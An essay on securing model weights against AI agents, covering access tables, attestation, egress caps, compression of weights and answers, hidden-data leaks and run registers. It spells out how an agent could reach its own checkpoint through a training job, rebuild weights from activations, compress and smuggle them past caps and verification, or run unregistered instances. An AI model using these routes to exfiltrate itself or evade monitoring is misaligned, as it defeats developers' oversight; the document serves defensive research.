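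Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI system as a "principal", a party with its own identity and access rights. The agent can then have narrower permissions than the employee using it, staff can tell from the logs which of them did what, and they can cut off the agent without locking out the employee. Cowork partly does this by giving each session a token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can revoke separately from the user's own login. Anthropic has not settled whether agents in general should have their own identity or inherit the user's, and suggests the answer may be a blend. The case for a separate identity is strong for access to weights, because a list of authorised agents is useless if the logs record the agent as an engineer.

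Least privilege means giving an agent's identity only the permissions its task needs. Shah and colleagues point out that a developer can apply this more strictly to agents than to people because agents do narrower jobs. A coding agent, unlike a human engineer, might manage with internet access that is read-only except for a short list of sites it can write to.

It is hard to decide which permissions a task needs. The developer of a phone app can declare in advance which permissions the app requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent has no such developer, only a user who types a request in ordinary language and may know nothing about security. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google's approach is to match an agent's permissions to its current task and its user's intent, rather than set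 them once, as was done in the past. This is sensible, but a program has to infer the user's intent and can get it wrong.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) finds that role-based access control, the most common way to write such rules, is insufficient for agents. It gives permissions to a job title, so every "research agent" could read every checkpoint. Attribute-based control also considers the task, the file and the time, so it could let one agent read one checkpoint for one evaluation until five o'clock. Mandatory access control adds rules that ordinary users can't relax. It might forbid any process labelled as an agent from opening any file labelled as weights, even if the file's owner has shared it with the whole company. Mandatory control suits weights particularly well because it doesn't depend on hundreds of employees setting folder permissions correctly.

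Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from old secrets, because a token that expires after fifteen minutes is useless to an agent that finds it in a log the next day. Expiry does little against an agent that uses a stolen token within seconds, so the token also has to grant only the access its task needs. Denying access by default limits an agent to the routes and files that someone has listed, which also blocks those that nobody thought to forbid.

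Binary allowlisting lets a machine run only the programs on a fixed list. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this control on employees' devices, where it mainly blocks malicious software. It is much weaker in an agent's sandbox, because agents routinely write new programs, and a list that includes the Python interpreter effectively allows anything an agent can write in Python. The control fits inference servers and weight stores better, since they run a small set of programs that rarely changes.

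The same report describes two-party authorisation at Anthropic, one of more than 100 new security controls there. An employee who needs access to weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An agent with a stolen password could not complete these steps alone. But once an engineer has completed them, an agent running under that engineer's account on the same machine may be able to use the open session. The second person approved the engineer's access and may not know the agent is there.

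Approvals also lose their value when there are too many. Claude Code's users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. Anthropic cut the number of prompts by 84% by enforcing a sandbox. Requests for weights should be rarer and more serious than a coding agent's prompts, so the 93% figure does not directly apply to them, but it suggests that a developer should count how often the second person refuses.

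Anthropic's 2025 controls are meant to resist "basic insiders", people without access to the systems that process weights. They do not cover "sophisticated insiders", who have such access or can request it for a limited time. This scope shows that the controls were not designed with agents in mind, since a research agent running on a machine with a loaded checkpoint would fall into the second group if it were a person. Anthropic also said that it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls and that it was not claiming total assurance. It used Claude to help review routine changes in code repositories that included security infrastructure, especially changes to less sensitive files. This is reasonable, but anyone claiming that the model cannot reach its weights would need to know whether its approval alone could ever let a change through.

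### A small access table

The table below shows permissions at an invented company that has followed most of this advice. Agents have their own identities, nobody has standing access to the store, and a second person has to approve the sensitive steps.

| | Checkpoint store | Inference servers | Training jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | No access | Send prompts through the scaffold | Edit job code, start jobs |
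| Research engineer | Read one named checkpoint for four hours, with a second person's approval | Send prompts | Edit job code, start and stop jobs |
| Operations engineer | No access | Install signed software, with a second person's approval | Stop jobs |
| Inference service | Read released checkpoints | Load and run models | No access |
| Training service | Read and write any checkpoint | No access | Run the job code |

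The agent can reach its weights indirectly, through the training service. An auditor could miss this by checking only the entry where "Coding agent" meets "Checkpoint store", which is "No access". The entry at the other end of the row allows the agent to edit job code and start jobs. The training service runs that code under the service's identity, which can read and write every checkpoint. With a few extra lines in an ordinary training script, the agent could open its own checkpoint and print some of the values to the job's log, which it is allowed to read to see how training went. A few different lines would overwrite a checkpoint or load one onto the training chips and start an instance. Whether the job could also send the file outside the company depends on the training cluster's network.

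None of this requires a software flaw or a stolen password, and every component behaves as its designers intended. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* describes the same effect in the automated systems that build and release software, where an agent's small permission to change code turns into the larger permissions of the system that runs the code. A table of direct permissions will always miss it. The relevant quantity is

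effective access of A = A's own permissions + the effective access of every identity that A can act through

where A can act through an identity if it can change the code that runs under it, read its credentials or give it instructions that it will follow. Because the definition refers to itself, the auditor has to keep following the links until no new permissions appear. In the table, this takes one step. At a real company with thousands of service accounts, it might take many steps, and somebody would have to repeat the work whenever an account changed.

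The same entry in the engineer's row also lets people bypass two-party authorisation. Instead of asking a colleague to approve access to a checkpoint, an engineer can write a training job that reads it.

One fix is to require a person to approve the agent's changes before a job runs. This works as long as the reviewer reads the code carefully and the agent doesn't hide what it does. A better fix is to give each job its own identity that can open only the checkpoints on the job's list, so a job for a small test model cannot open any others. Neither fix helps when the task is to train or study model M itself, because then M's weights belong on the list.

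The table also needs a row for the software that enforces it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses a generic AI lab where internal coding agents can read the code and documentation of their own safeguards and can technically try to change them. In such a lab, an agent could give itself a permission by editing the table.

### Agents that do machine-learning research

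For an agent whose experiments involve weights directly, the simplest solution is to put it on the authorised list for the checkpoints it studies. This is honest, but the developer can then claim only that the model cannot reach its weights except where the developer allows it, and the exceptions may cover the company's most capable agents.

Shah and colleagues suggest another approach, originally for human staff. A developer would build and harden interfaces for the standard steps of model development, so that fewer people could access the weights on their own. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model already do something similar. The customer uploads training data and can use the resulting model, but never receives the weights file.

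A research agent might use the interface to send a request that names a checkpoint, a dataset and some settings. A service with access to the store would then run its own reviewed code on the weights. It would return a record of how the error fell and a label for the new checkpoint after a training request, or scores after a test request. The agent would compare labels and scores without handling any files. The service would always save results under a new label, so no request could overwrite an existing checkpoint.

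Deciding which results are safe to return is harder than it looks. Researchers who study how models work often want a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. These are not parameters, but they can give parameters away. Much of a model consists of steps that multiply a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*:

*y* = *Wx*

If *x* has *d* entries, someone who can see both *x* and *y* for *d* independent inputs can solve for *W*. If the inputs are the columns of a table *X* and the matching outputs are the columns of *Y*, then *Y* = *WX*, so *W* = *YX*⁻¹. A layer with 10,000 inputs would require about 10,000 tokens of text, which is a small experiment. Rounding makes the answer inexact, but extra examples reduce the error. Carlini and colleagues used related algebra to recover the final layer of OpenAI's models with far less access.

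An interface that returns raw activations from both sides of a layer therefore comes close to returning the weights themselves. The service could return only summaries, such as averages or the few strongest activations, or limit how many values an agent can collect from one layer. Customers might also recover weights through ordinary queries, and Shah and colleagues propose detecting such attempts and limiting the rate of requests. Each restriction also hinders some legitimate experiments.

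Research on new training methods is the biggest problem. An agent that has invented a better way to update weights has to run its own code on them, because a list of approved operations won't include a new method. The developer can have the agent work on a small stand-in model with unimportant weights, then ask a person to review the code before it runs on M. But some faults appear only at full scale. An engineer would then have to reproduce them and report back to the agent, because the usual diagnostic files contain whatever was in memory, including weights.

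The interface also has to be custom software, which in Anthropic's experience is the part most likely to fail. It sits next to the weights and accepts complicated requests from agents that are good at finding flaws. Even so, it is better to focus on securing the interface than on securing hundreds of research machines with full copies of the weights. Remote interfaces seem practical now for testing models and routine fine-tuning. For agents that develop new training methods, a developer probably has to choose between slower research and a weaker claim.

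### Encryption and keys for approved software

Encryption at rest makes the checkpoint unreadable on disk without a key, and encryption in transit does the same for data crossing a network. Both are standard and protect against someone who steals a disk or taps a cable. They do little against an agent logged in to an account that has permission to read the checkpoint, because the storage system decrypts the file for that account automatically.

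The weights also have to be decrypted before chips can compute with them. Cryptographers can compute on data that stays encrypted, but Shah and colleagues consider their methods still too inefficient for large language models. The practical alternative is confidential computing. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read, even software run by the machine's owner. The processor encrypts data that leaves it, using keys the manufacturer built into the hardware.

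Protection on graphics chips is less complete than this description suggests. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that current confidential computing on Nvidia's chips controls which software may read the chip's main memory but does not encrypt it. The chip uses the weights for every token, so constantly decrypting them would be too slow. Someone who can probe the hardware might therefore still read the weights. Jain and colleagues write that enclaves add a delay of roughly 10–20% and that most inference runs without them. Shah and colleagues think enclaves could in principle protect a model throughout its life, but are easier to use for inference because in training they require bigger changes to the infrastructure and make it harder for engineers to find faults.

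An enclave is useful for access control mainly because it can prove what software is running inside it. In a process called attestation, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which changes if any part of the software changes, and signs it with a built-in key. A key service can then release the decryption key only if the fingerprint is on an approved list. An agent that copied an encrypted checkpoint to its sandbox couldn't decrypt it, because the sandbox does not run approved software.

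The Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open standard released in September 2026 by the confidential computing company OPAQUE, specifies such an exchange. It is for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own machines. Pogorelec (2026) describes the steps in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. A machine requesting the weights first gets a challenge, which is a single-use random value, from a key broker. The machine's hardware then signs a report that ties together the challenge, the software's fingerprint and a temporary encryption key. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that the manufacturer has not revoked any of the certificates, and that the report is fresh. If everything meets the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the key to the weights so that only that machine can decrypt it. The developer can withdraw access later.

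The standard is at an early stage. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but Pogorelec found that the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key in an ordinary program. The 91 published tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. Further testing would not enable the broker to distinguish a real signature from one made with a key that an attacker has physically extracted from a chip. Researchers have carried out physical attacks on these chips, and OPAQUE refers to that work without claiming to have solved the problem.

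CloakLM makes it harder to reconstruct a model from the unencrypted memory. Standard inference software places weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so an attacker who captures the raw memory can work out the model's structure. CloakLM scatters the blocks, shuffles the layers and slows suspicious bulk reads over the connection between the main processor and the graphics chip. The inference software keeps a map of the rearranged weights and runs at nearly its normal speed. Jain and colleagues describe the goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They designed it against outsiders: a neighbouring machine, another customer's graphics chip on the same internal network, or someone with a probe in the data centre. They state that it does not defend against an attacker who has taken over the serving machine's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, since that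 attacker can read the map.

CloakLM would hinder outsiders such as an agent on a neighbouring machine, but an agent that had taken control of the inference server would bypass it.

None of these measures stops code that runs inside the trusted boundary. Attestation shows which software is running but not whether it is safe. If the approved inference program has a flaw that lets a caller read its memory, its fingerprint still matches and the broker still releases the key. If a training job runs an agent's code inside the enclave, that code can read the decrypted weights. An agent with a stolen inference credential can start another instance on a fully attested server without breaking the encryption.

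The boundary also depends on who can add to the approved list. Developers update their inference software often, and each update has a new fingerprint that a person or an automated system must add to the list. If agents write much of the code and the build system adds new versions automatically, an agent can get its own code approved through its ordinary work. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep the list outside the build system and require two people to review what changed before approving each new entry.

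## Can limits on outgoing data keep the weights inside?

Permissions and encryption fail if an attacker gets the right login or key. A cap on outgoing data, also called an egress limit, relies instead on the size of the weights. Unlike a stolen password, a terabyte of weights takes a long time to send over a slow connection, regardless of who sends it or what permissions they have.

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued for limiting how much data a developer's inference servers can send out, so that even an attacker who had completely taken over those servers could not upload the weights. The developer would have to count the data on every cable that leaves the data centre, which is much simpler than finding every flaw in an operating system. It would not have to predict how an attacker would get in.

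Greenblatt said that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post. He thought there was about a 25% chance that caps could fairly cheaply force attackers to get past a data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that serious work on caps would be useful even without such a strong guarantee.

### How long a transfer takes

The shortest time in which someone can send the weights out is

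*T* = *W* / (*c* × *E*)

where *W* is the size of the weights, *c* is the factor by which the sender has compressed them, and *E* is the cap, meaning the most data that can leave in a day. For weights of 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and a cap of 10 gigabytes a day:

- without compression, *T* = 1,000 / (1 × 10) = 100 days
- with 16-fold compression, *T* = 1,000 / (16 × 10) = 6.25 days

The delay helps only if somebody notices the transfer before it ends. If staff have a probability *p* of detecting it each day, the chance that a *T*-day transfer finishes undetected is (1 − *p*)^*T*. At 1% a day, that chance is 37% for the 100-day transfer and 94% for the 6-day one.

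An attacker can get around a daily cap on outgoing data by sending the weights out over many days. But if developers cap the total data the servers send during the model's service life at less than the size of the compressed weights, a complete copy cannot leave by any route the cap covers. Greenblatt hoped that developers could get close to a cap this low for their most capable models. Whether they can depends on how much data the servers have to send in normal operation.

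### Why one cap for a whole service is too loose

Suppose a service sends its customers 100 billion tokens a day. This number is realistic, since Greenblatt cites a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At 2 bytes per token, the service sends 200 gigabytes a day, and any lower cap would cut customers off. But with a cap of 200 gigabytes a day, an attacker who controlled all of the output could send out the 1-terabyte weights in five days, or in seven and a half hours with 16-fold compression.

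Greenblatt expected a better ratio for a developer's best model. He started from Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb that calls for training a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. He reasoned that the best model would probably generate at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens as it had trained on, and perhaps far fewer. If demand were higher, the developer would do better to spend more on training a better model. He conceded that the argument fits cheaper models less well, because developers deliberately train them for heavy use.

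The service in the example would send out data totalling 73 times the size of its weights in a year, so a lifetime cap on uncompressed output would be useless. Greenblatt's own calculation assumes a much larger model and very effective compression of its answers. He imagined a GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for each of the world's 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in total. If each token compressed to a tenth of a bit, the books would fit into 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

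Until answers shrink that much, a developer has to divide the cap among its servers. If a service has 1,000 inference servers that each send 200 megabytes on an average day, the developer might cap each at 400 megabytes to allow for busy periods. An agent that controlled one server would then need 2,500 days to send a terabyte of weights, or 156 days with 16-fold compression. With 100 servers, it would need 25 days, or about a day and a half with compression. Caps per server therefore work best against an agent that controls only a few machines. But the servers probably all run the same software, so a flaw that gives an agent control of one may give it control of the rest.

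Each route also needs its own cap. The servers send out logs, fault reports and whatever engineers request during maintenance, as well as answers to customers. Suppose the logs normally come to 1 gigabyte a day and the only cap is 200 gigabytes a day on all outgoing data. On a day when customers use 150 gigabytes, an attacker could send almost 50 gigabytes of weights through the log connection without exceeding the cap. Capping that connection at 2 gigabytes a day would lengthen the full transfer to 500 days, or 31 with 16-fold compression.

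Some network routes need to carry very little outgoing data. The package service that OpenAI's agents exploited in 2026 existed to bring software in, so a low cap on outgoing data would not have disrupted its normal use. The cap would have hindered a transfer of weights but probably not the attack on Hugging Face, because the commands for breaking into a server require little data.

A cap on the answers sent to customers can also be tied to their requests. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends a "one-in-one-out" policy, under which a message may leave an inference server only if it matches a request that came in. Software on the server then could not start a transfer by itself. But an agent with an inference credential can also send requests, so the recommendation also includes checking users' identities.

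The server must not enforce its own cap on outgoing data, because an agent that controlled the server could lift it. Greenblatt suggests splitting the signal in the fibre-optic cable and having several separate devices count the data, some built from hardware with a different manufacturing history. The developer could also use cables that are physically too slow to carry the weights out in a reasonable time. The devices would also have to limit hidden signals, such as patterns in the exact timing of messages, which carry information that a byte count misses.

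### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Developers already compress models to run them on cheaper hardware. Brown notes that companies commonly serve models at half or a quarter of their original size, so *W* in the formula should be the size of the smallest useful copy the developer keeps. Ordinary compression has to produce a model that runs fast, but someone who only wants to get the file out can compress it much further and then spend days repairing it elsewhere.

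Brown tested this on Qwen2, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The method splits each layer's weights into small groups and clusters similar groups together. The compressed file stores a typical group for each cluster and a short label identifying each group's cluster. The method then repeats this on the remaining errors up to four times. The recipient rebuilds approximate weights from the file and trains them further to recover the model. For the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, this further training used 1 billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01% of what Alibaba had used in training.

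The results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, were:

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
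| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

Compression to 1.15 bits reduces the size about 14-fold (16 divided by 1.15), though Brown describes the result as 16-fold compression without a loss in performance. The exam also understates the damage from compression. On ordinary web text, the repaired model gave the correct next token a probability about a third lower, on average, than the original did.

The larger model lost much more, but it had only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller one received, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from its size. Brown argues that larger models may compress better, because the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 stayed numerically close to the originals even at 0.1 bits per parameter, which would be 160-fold compression. But nobody ran that compressed model through the full tests, and small numerical errors in the weights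 do not guarantee good answers. The evidence for 8- to 14-fold compression of a small model is decent, while the 100-fold figure in the paper's summary is a conjecture.

If an agent compressed its weights to copy itself out, the copy would arrive damaged, and somebody at the other end would have to rent chips and retrain it before it worked properly. Staff might also notice the computing time used for compression inside the data centre, although it might not stand out on a research cluster, where compressing models is a normal job.

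Brown then estimated how long a theft would take if the attacker had to hide the data inside normal answers. The imagined attacker controls the inference server and 200,000 fake customer accounts, which is 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users. A tenth of each answer's bits carry hidden data. In this section's notation, where *c* is greater than one, the estimate is

*T* = *W* / (*c* × *E* × *N* × *s*)

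where *E* is now the data each user receives in a day, *N* is the number of fake accounts and *s* is the share of the data that the attacker can use. For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, Brown's assumptions give these times:

| What each user receives in a day | Uncompressed weights | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
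| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

With text alone and a 0.1% chance of detection per day, compression raises the attacker's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. Sending one image a day shortens the theft even more than 32-fold compression does. The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic, because Brown assumes the same chance of detection however much the attacker sends and ignores the time needed to compress the file. Even so, a cap set for a text service would have to be much higher if the same servers also sent images and audio.

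Brown proposes limiting data transfers inside the company. The language model's server would send text to separate machines that produce the images and voice, and only those machines would need a high-bandwidth connection to customers. The paper also recommends capping uploads at the minimum that legitimate use requires and using packet inspection to check that outgoing data has the expected format.

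Brown tested three other defences that change the weights:

- Extra training can make the weights harder to compress. It made the compressed file only 3–10% larger, which would lengthen a six-day transfer by less than a day.
- The server can regularly rearrange the weights in ways that leave the answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Greenblatt suggested something similar. Brown found a way to undo much of the rearrangement and make a single recovered layer useful again with little training, though recovering a whole model this way looked much harder.
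- A hidden watermark in the weights can record when and where the developer made that copy. Adding one took a tenth of a second on one chip, and it survived further training. Brown did not test it against someone deliberately trying to remove it.

Brown considers the watermark the most attractive option because it is cheap and works. It does nothing to keep the weights inside, but it would help a developer trace a leaked copy to the server it came from, if somebody found the copy.

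### Shrinking the answers to allow a tighter cap

A developer can also compress the model's answers. The cap on outgoing data can then be lower, which reduces how much an attacker can send out.

Greenblatt's scheme uses two data centres and two models. The inner centre holds the strong model, and the outer one communicates with customers. Both have a copy of a weaker model whose theft would matter less. The inner centre generates an answer and compresses it with arithmetic coding, which uses few bits for text that the weaker model predicts well. A token to which the weaker model gives probability *q* takes about log₂(1/*q*) bits, so a token predicted at 50% takes one bit and a token predicted at 99% takes about a seventieth of a bit. The outer centre runs the same weaker model to turn the bits back into text. It already has the customer's question, so the inner centre doesn't need to send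 it.

For the post, Fabien Roger ran a small experiment in which he trained a small Pythia model to imitate a larger one. The larger model's answers took less than one bit per token, compared with the 16 bits assumed in the example. Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write predictably. At 0.1 bits per token, a batch with ten new tokens for each of 128 customers would hold only about 100 bits of content, so even the addressing information on each message would be a problem. He therefore assumed that the developer would write its own network protocol to avoid the usual overhead.

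Compression also makes hiding data harder. Normal text can be worded in many interchangeable ways, and an attacker can hide a message in the choice of wording. Compressed text has much less redundancy, so an attacker who replaces some of its bits will probably give customers strange answers.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far such compression can go with current models. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic, and the paper names caps on outgoing data as an application. They tried three methods:

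1. Lossless compression returns exactly the original text. With a general-purpose model as the predictor, conversations shrank to 0.18 of their size. Small add-ons trained on particular topics, such as code or fiction, halved this to 0.09. When software had to choose the add-on from the customer's question alone, the result was 0.10.
2. A rewrite keeps the content but not the wording. The model answers, then restates its answer as briefly as it can, and the system compresses the short version. On competition mathematics this reached 0.039, or 0.034 when the system picked the most compressible of ten rewrites.
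3. In the third method, the strong model writes no answer at all. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, attempts the problem and asks ten yes/no questions about its attempt. Opus, the large model, replies with one bit each, and Haiku revises its answer. Since the inner centre can run its own copy of Haiku and work out the questions, only the ten bits need to leave. This is 0.0006 to 0.004 of the size of a full answer from Opus.

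Applied to the invented service that sends 200 gigabytes a day, these ratios would change the minimum transfer time as follows:

| How answers leave | Data out per day | Days to send 1 TB | Days with 16-fold compression of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 200 GB | 5 | 0.3 |
| Lossless (0.09) | 18 GB | 56 | 3.5 |
| Short rewrite (0.034) | 6.8 GB | 147 | 9 |
| Ten yes/no answers (0.0006–0.004) | 0.12–0.8 GB | 1,250–8,333 | 78–521 |

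Lossless compression roughly offsets a thief's compression of the weights. Only the third method does much more than offset it, and the evidence that this method preserves quality is weak. Rinberg and colleagues report that ten answers recovered 23–72% of the problems that Haiku originally got wrong and Opus got right on easier benchmarks, and 7–38% on harder ones. The 72% figure is based on only 12 problems.

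On primary-school mathematics problems, Haiku recovered 19% of the gap when it answered its own questions and 23% when Opus answered them. On algebra and competition mathematics, it did slightly better with its own answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from Haiku checking its own work, and the ten bits from Opus often added little. Opus could also see the correct solution when it replied, which it could not in real use. The experiments did not include open-ended tasks such as writing or advice, where there is no simple yes or no.

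The paper combines the three methods in a layered design. The most capable model would send only yes/no answers to a smaller gateway model, which would write the full response for the customer. Less capable models would have looser caps on outgoing data. If ten bits were not enough for a good response, the system would try a short rewrite and then lossless compression. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the layers make sense only if risk rises with capability. If every model above a certain size is extremely dangerous, a looser cap for the second-best one gains little.

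Each fallback also uses up part of the cap, so the saving depends on how often ten bits suffice. Coding agents may need the fallbacks especially often, because customers want the program that the strong model would write, and a weaker model may be unable to produce it from hints. Lossless compression would preserve the program, but both data centres would have to compute exactly the same probabilities. Chips often produce slightly different results for the same calculation, and one small mismatch can garble everything after it.

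Developers can also reduce outgoing data without compression. Many systems generate several drafts and show the customer one, or produce long reasoning that nobody outside reads. Greenblatt suggests keeping the unseen drafts and reasoning in the inner centre. Staff and their agents could also work in a neighbouring data centre with its own outgoing cap, so that large experiments would never use the outside connection. This matters most for research on a model's internals. A single list of 10,000 activations takes 20 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, as much as 10,000 tokens of text, so a cap designed for text would stop such research if the results had to leave the building.

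### What Anthropic has said about its caps

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had placed "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls around the computing environments that hold its weights. When the controls detect unusually heavy outgoing traffic, security systems can block it. In the accompanying report, Anthropic called these controls more experimental than its other new ones, most of which followed established practice. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to send the weights out before staff noticed.

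According to the report, setting caps also improved Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to attacks, because the company had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and why. The formula does not capture this benefit. In the shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic promised further work on the caps.

Neither document gives the size of the caps, lists the routes they cover or estimates how long a transfer would take under them. Keeping the exact values secret is understandable, but an outsider can't calculate *T* without them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites Anthropic as a company that uses egress limits for "strong guarantees" against exfiltration. Anthropic itself was more cautious in 2025, describing strong protection as something it expected to achieve later.

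Anthropic presented the caps as a step towards air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary for weights. Its later statements are mostly about air-gapping. In February 2026 it listed a possible project to build a small mock research environment with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections. By May it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, according to *Previous goals*, an archive of Anthropic's safety plans. In October it reported that it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much they slowed work, and that it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments soon.

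The October roadmap does not mention bandwidth caps. This is weak evidence about whether Anthropic has tightened them, because the public version omits details that might help attackers.

### Slow leaks, physical removal and links between data centres

An attacker can stay below any daily cap by sending the data more slowly. A commenter on Greenblatt's post calculated how long a 640-gigabyte model would take to leak if each conversation with a popular model carried out 128 bytes. It would take more than 40 years at 10 million conversations a month, but about five months at a billion a month. The attacker would have to tamper with nearly every conversation, which Greenblatt thinks would be hard to hide for so long.

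Checking the content of answers can reduce how much data leaks this way but can't stop it entirely. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested inference verification, which recomputes a sample of outputs to see whether they match the declared model. Some attacks that hid a few hundredths of a bit in each token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, the invented service's 100 billion daily tokens could carry 375 megabytes of hidden data. Leaking the 1-terabyte weights would then take more than seven years, or 167 days with 16-fold compression.

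A developer therefore has to compare *T* with how long staff take to notice a small, steady leak and how long the weights remain worth taking. A hundred days may be plenty for a checkpoint that the developer will soon replace, but too short for a model whose abilities would still be dangerous in a year. Running totals per server, route and customer account help reveal slow leaks, because a transfer that looks harmless each day may look odd over six months.

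Caps also protect only large secrets. The passwords, encryption keys and training methods that an agent might find on its way to the weights fit easily under any practical cap. The difference between two models might fit too. Rinberg and colleagues' topic add-ons, for example, are small files that change how a much larger model behaves. If the base model is public or has already leaked, a thief may need only such an add-on to obtain a private variant, which would make *W* smaller.

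Network caps don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, since a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. Greenblatt proposes a data centre with one entrance, thick walls, searches on the way out and staff who work in groups and watch each other. He considers it a big win if attackers have to resort to physical methods. He is probably right when the attacker is the model itself, because it would need a human accomplice.

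But the developer may not control the data centre that holds the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a corporate espionage team at Amazon, Microsoft or Google could extract weights from an inference machine in its own company's data centre without much difficulty. The post gives reasons for this but reports no actual case. In its 2025 report, Anthropic requires outside partners to apply equivalent security controls, including protection against insiders. In October 2026, it added the physical security of data centres to its goals as it builds more of its own.

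Links between data centres are harder to cap than links to customers, because developers use them to move weights. If a company releases a 1-terabyte model at 20 sites, a limit of 10 gigabytes a day on each link would delay every site by more than three months, so the company will exempt these transfers or give them a much higher cap. An agent that could trigger such a transfer, or choose its destination, could move the weights to a site with weaker limits and send them out from there. The loosest cap at any site that holds a copy then determines how well the weights are protected.

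One remedy is to plan each transfer of weights in advance. Two people would approve the file, the destination and the time, and the high cap would apply only to that transfer. Greenblatt suggests an even simpler way to move a model from a training centre to an inference centre, which is to carry it on a physical device under guard. That may suit a few major releases a year, but not the checkpoints that researchers exchange every day.

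### Access that sends nothing out

The formula for *T* applies only to copying the weights out of the data centre. An agent can start an unauthorised instance, or read or alter a checkpoint from inside the data centre, without any large transfer. Greenblatt remains concerned about attackers who run the model in place, though he thinks this is probably much less harmful than losing the weights. He suspects that a developer could make it hard to do for long without detection, but upload caps do little to help. The instance's messages look like any other output, and they never pass through the capped connection if the instance works for other agents in the same data centre.

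## What has to be monitored while models are running?

When an agent misuses weights without sending them out of the data centre, staff can notice only from records of what happens on the machines themselves. Five kinds of record matter most:

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and writes of checkpoint files | Which identity opened which file, when, and how much of it | Whether a person or an agent was using that identity; any use of weights already in a server's memory |
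| Use of credentials | Which login or key opened which system, and from which machine | Whether the rightful holder was using it |
| Network flows | How much data moved between which machines | The content, if it was encrypted; anything that stayed on one machine |
| Commands run by agents | What an agent told a machine to do | What a program went on to do after the agent started it |
| Jobs on the accelerators (AI chips) | Which chips are busy, and for which job | Which model they are running, unless other software records it |

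Staff often have to combine these records. For example, the coding agent at the invented company could reach its own weights by editing a training job. The file log would show the training service reading a checkpoint, as it does all day. The command log would show the agent editing a script and starting a job, which is its normal work. Staff would see the problem only if they could match the job that opened the checkpoint to the one the agent edited, so every record needs a job number, a reliable time and the agent's own identity.

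Monitoring also requires a rule for what counts as wrong. The simplest is to raise an alarm about any read that isn't on a list of agents, files and operations that the developer fixed in advance. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic cut standing access to systems that hold weights, made its internal services prove their identity to one another, and expanded its infrastructure monitoring. These changes would make such a rule work better. A stray read stands out more when there are fewer permitted readers, and the name in the log is more likely to be right if services have to prove who they are.

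According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, the log should also include two rarer events: restoring a backup, which creates a fresh copy of the weights, and using special debugging features.

### Matching running jobs against a register

A register of instances lists every approved job, the checkpoint it uses, the machines it runs on, who approved it and when it should end. Staff can compare the register with a separate measurement of what the chips are doing:

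unexplained work = work measured on the chips − work listed in the register

Suppose a cluster has 512 chips, the register lists jobs on 480 of them, and power meters show that 496 are busy. Sixteen chips are doing something nobody has approved. This could be an experiment that someone forgot to register, a crashed job that never released its chips, or an unauthorised copy of a model.

OpenAI announced a register called Control Room on 9 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works:

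1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code requests an ID from Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is acceptably safe.
2. The job attaches this ID to every request it sends to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips.
3. The engine checks with Control Room before it answers.
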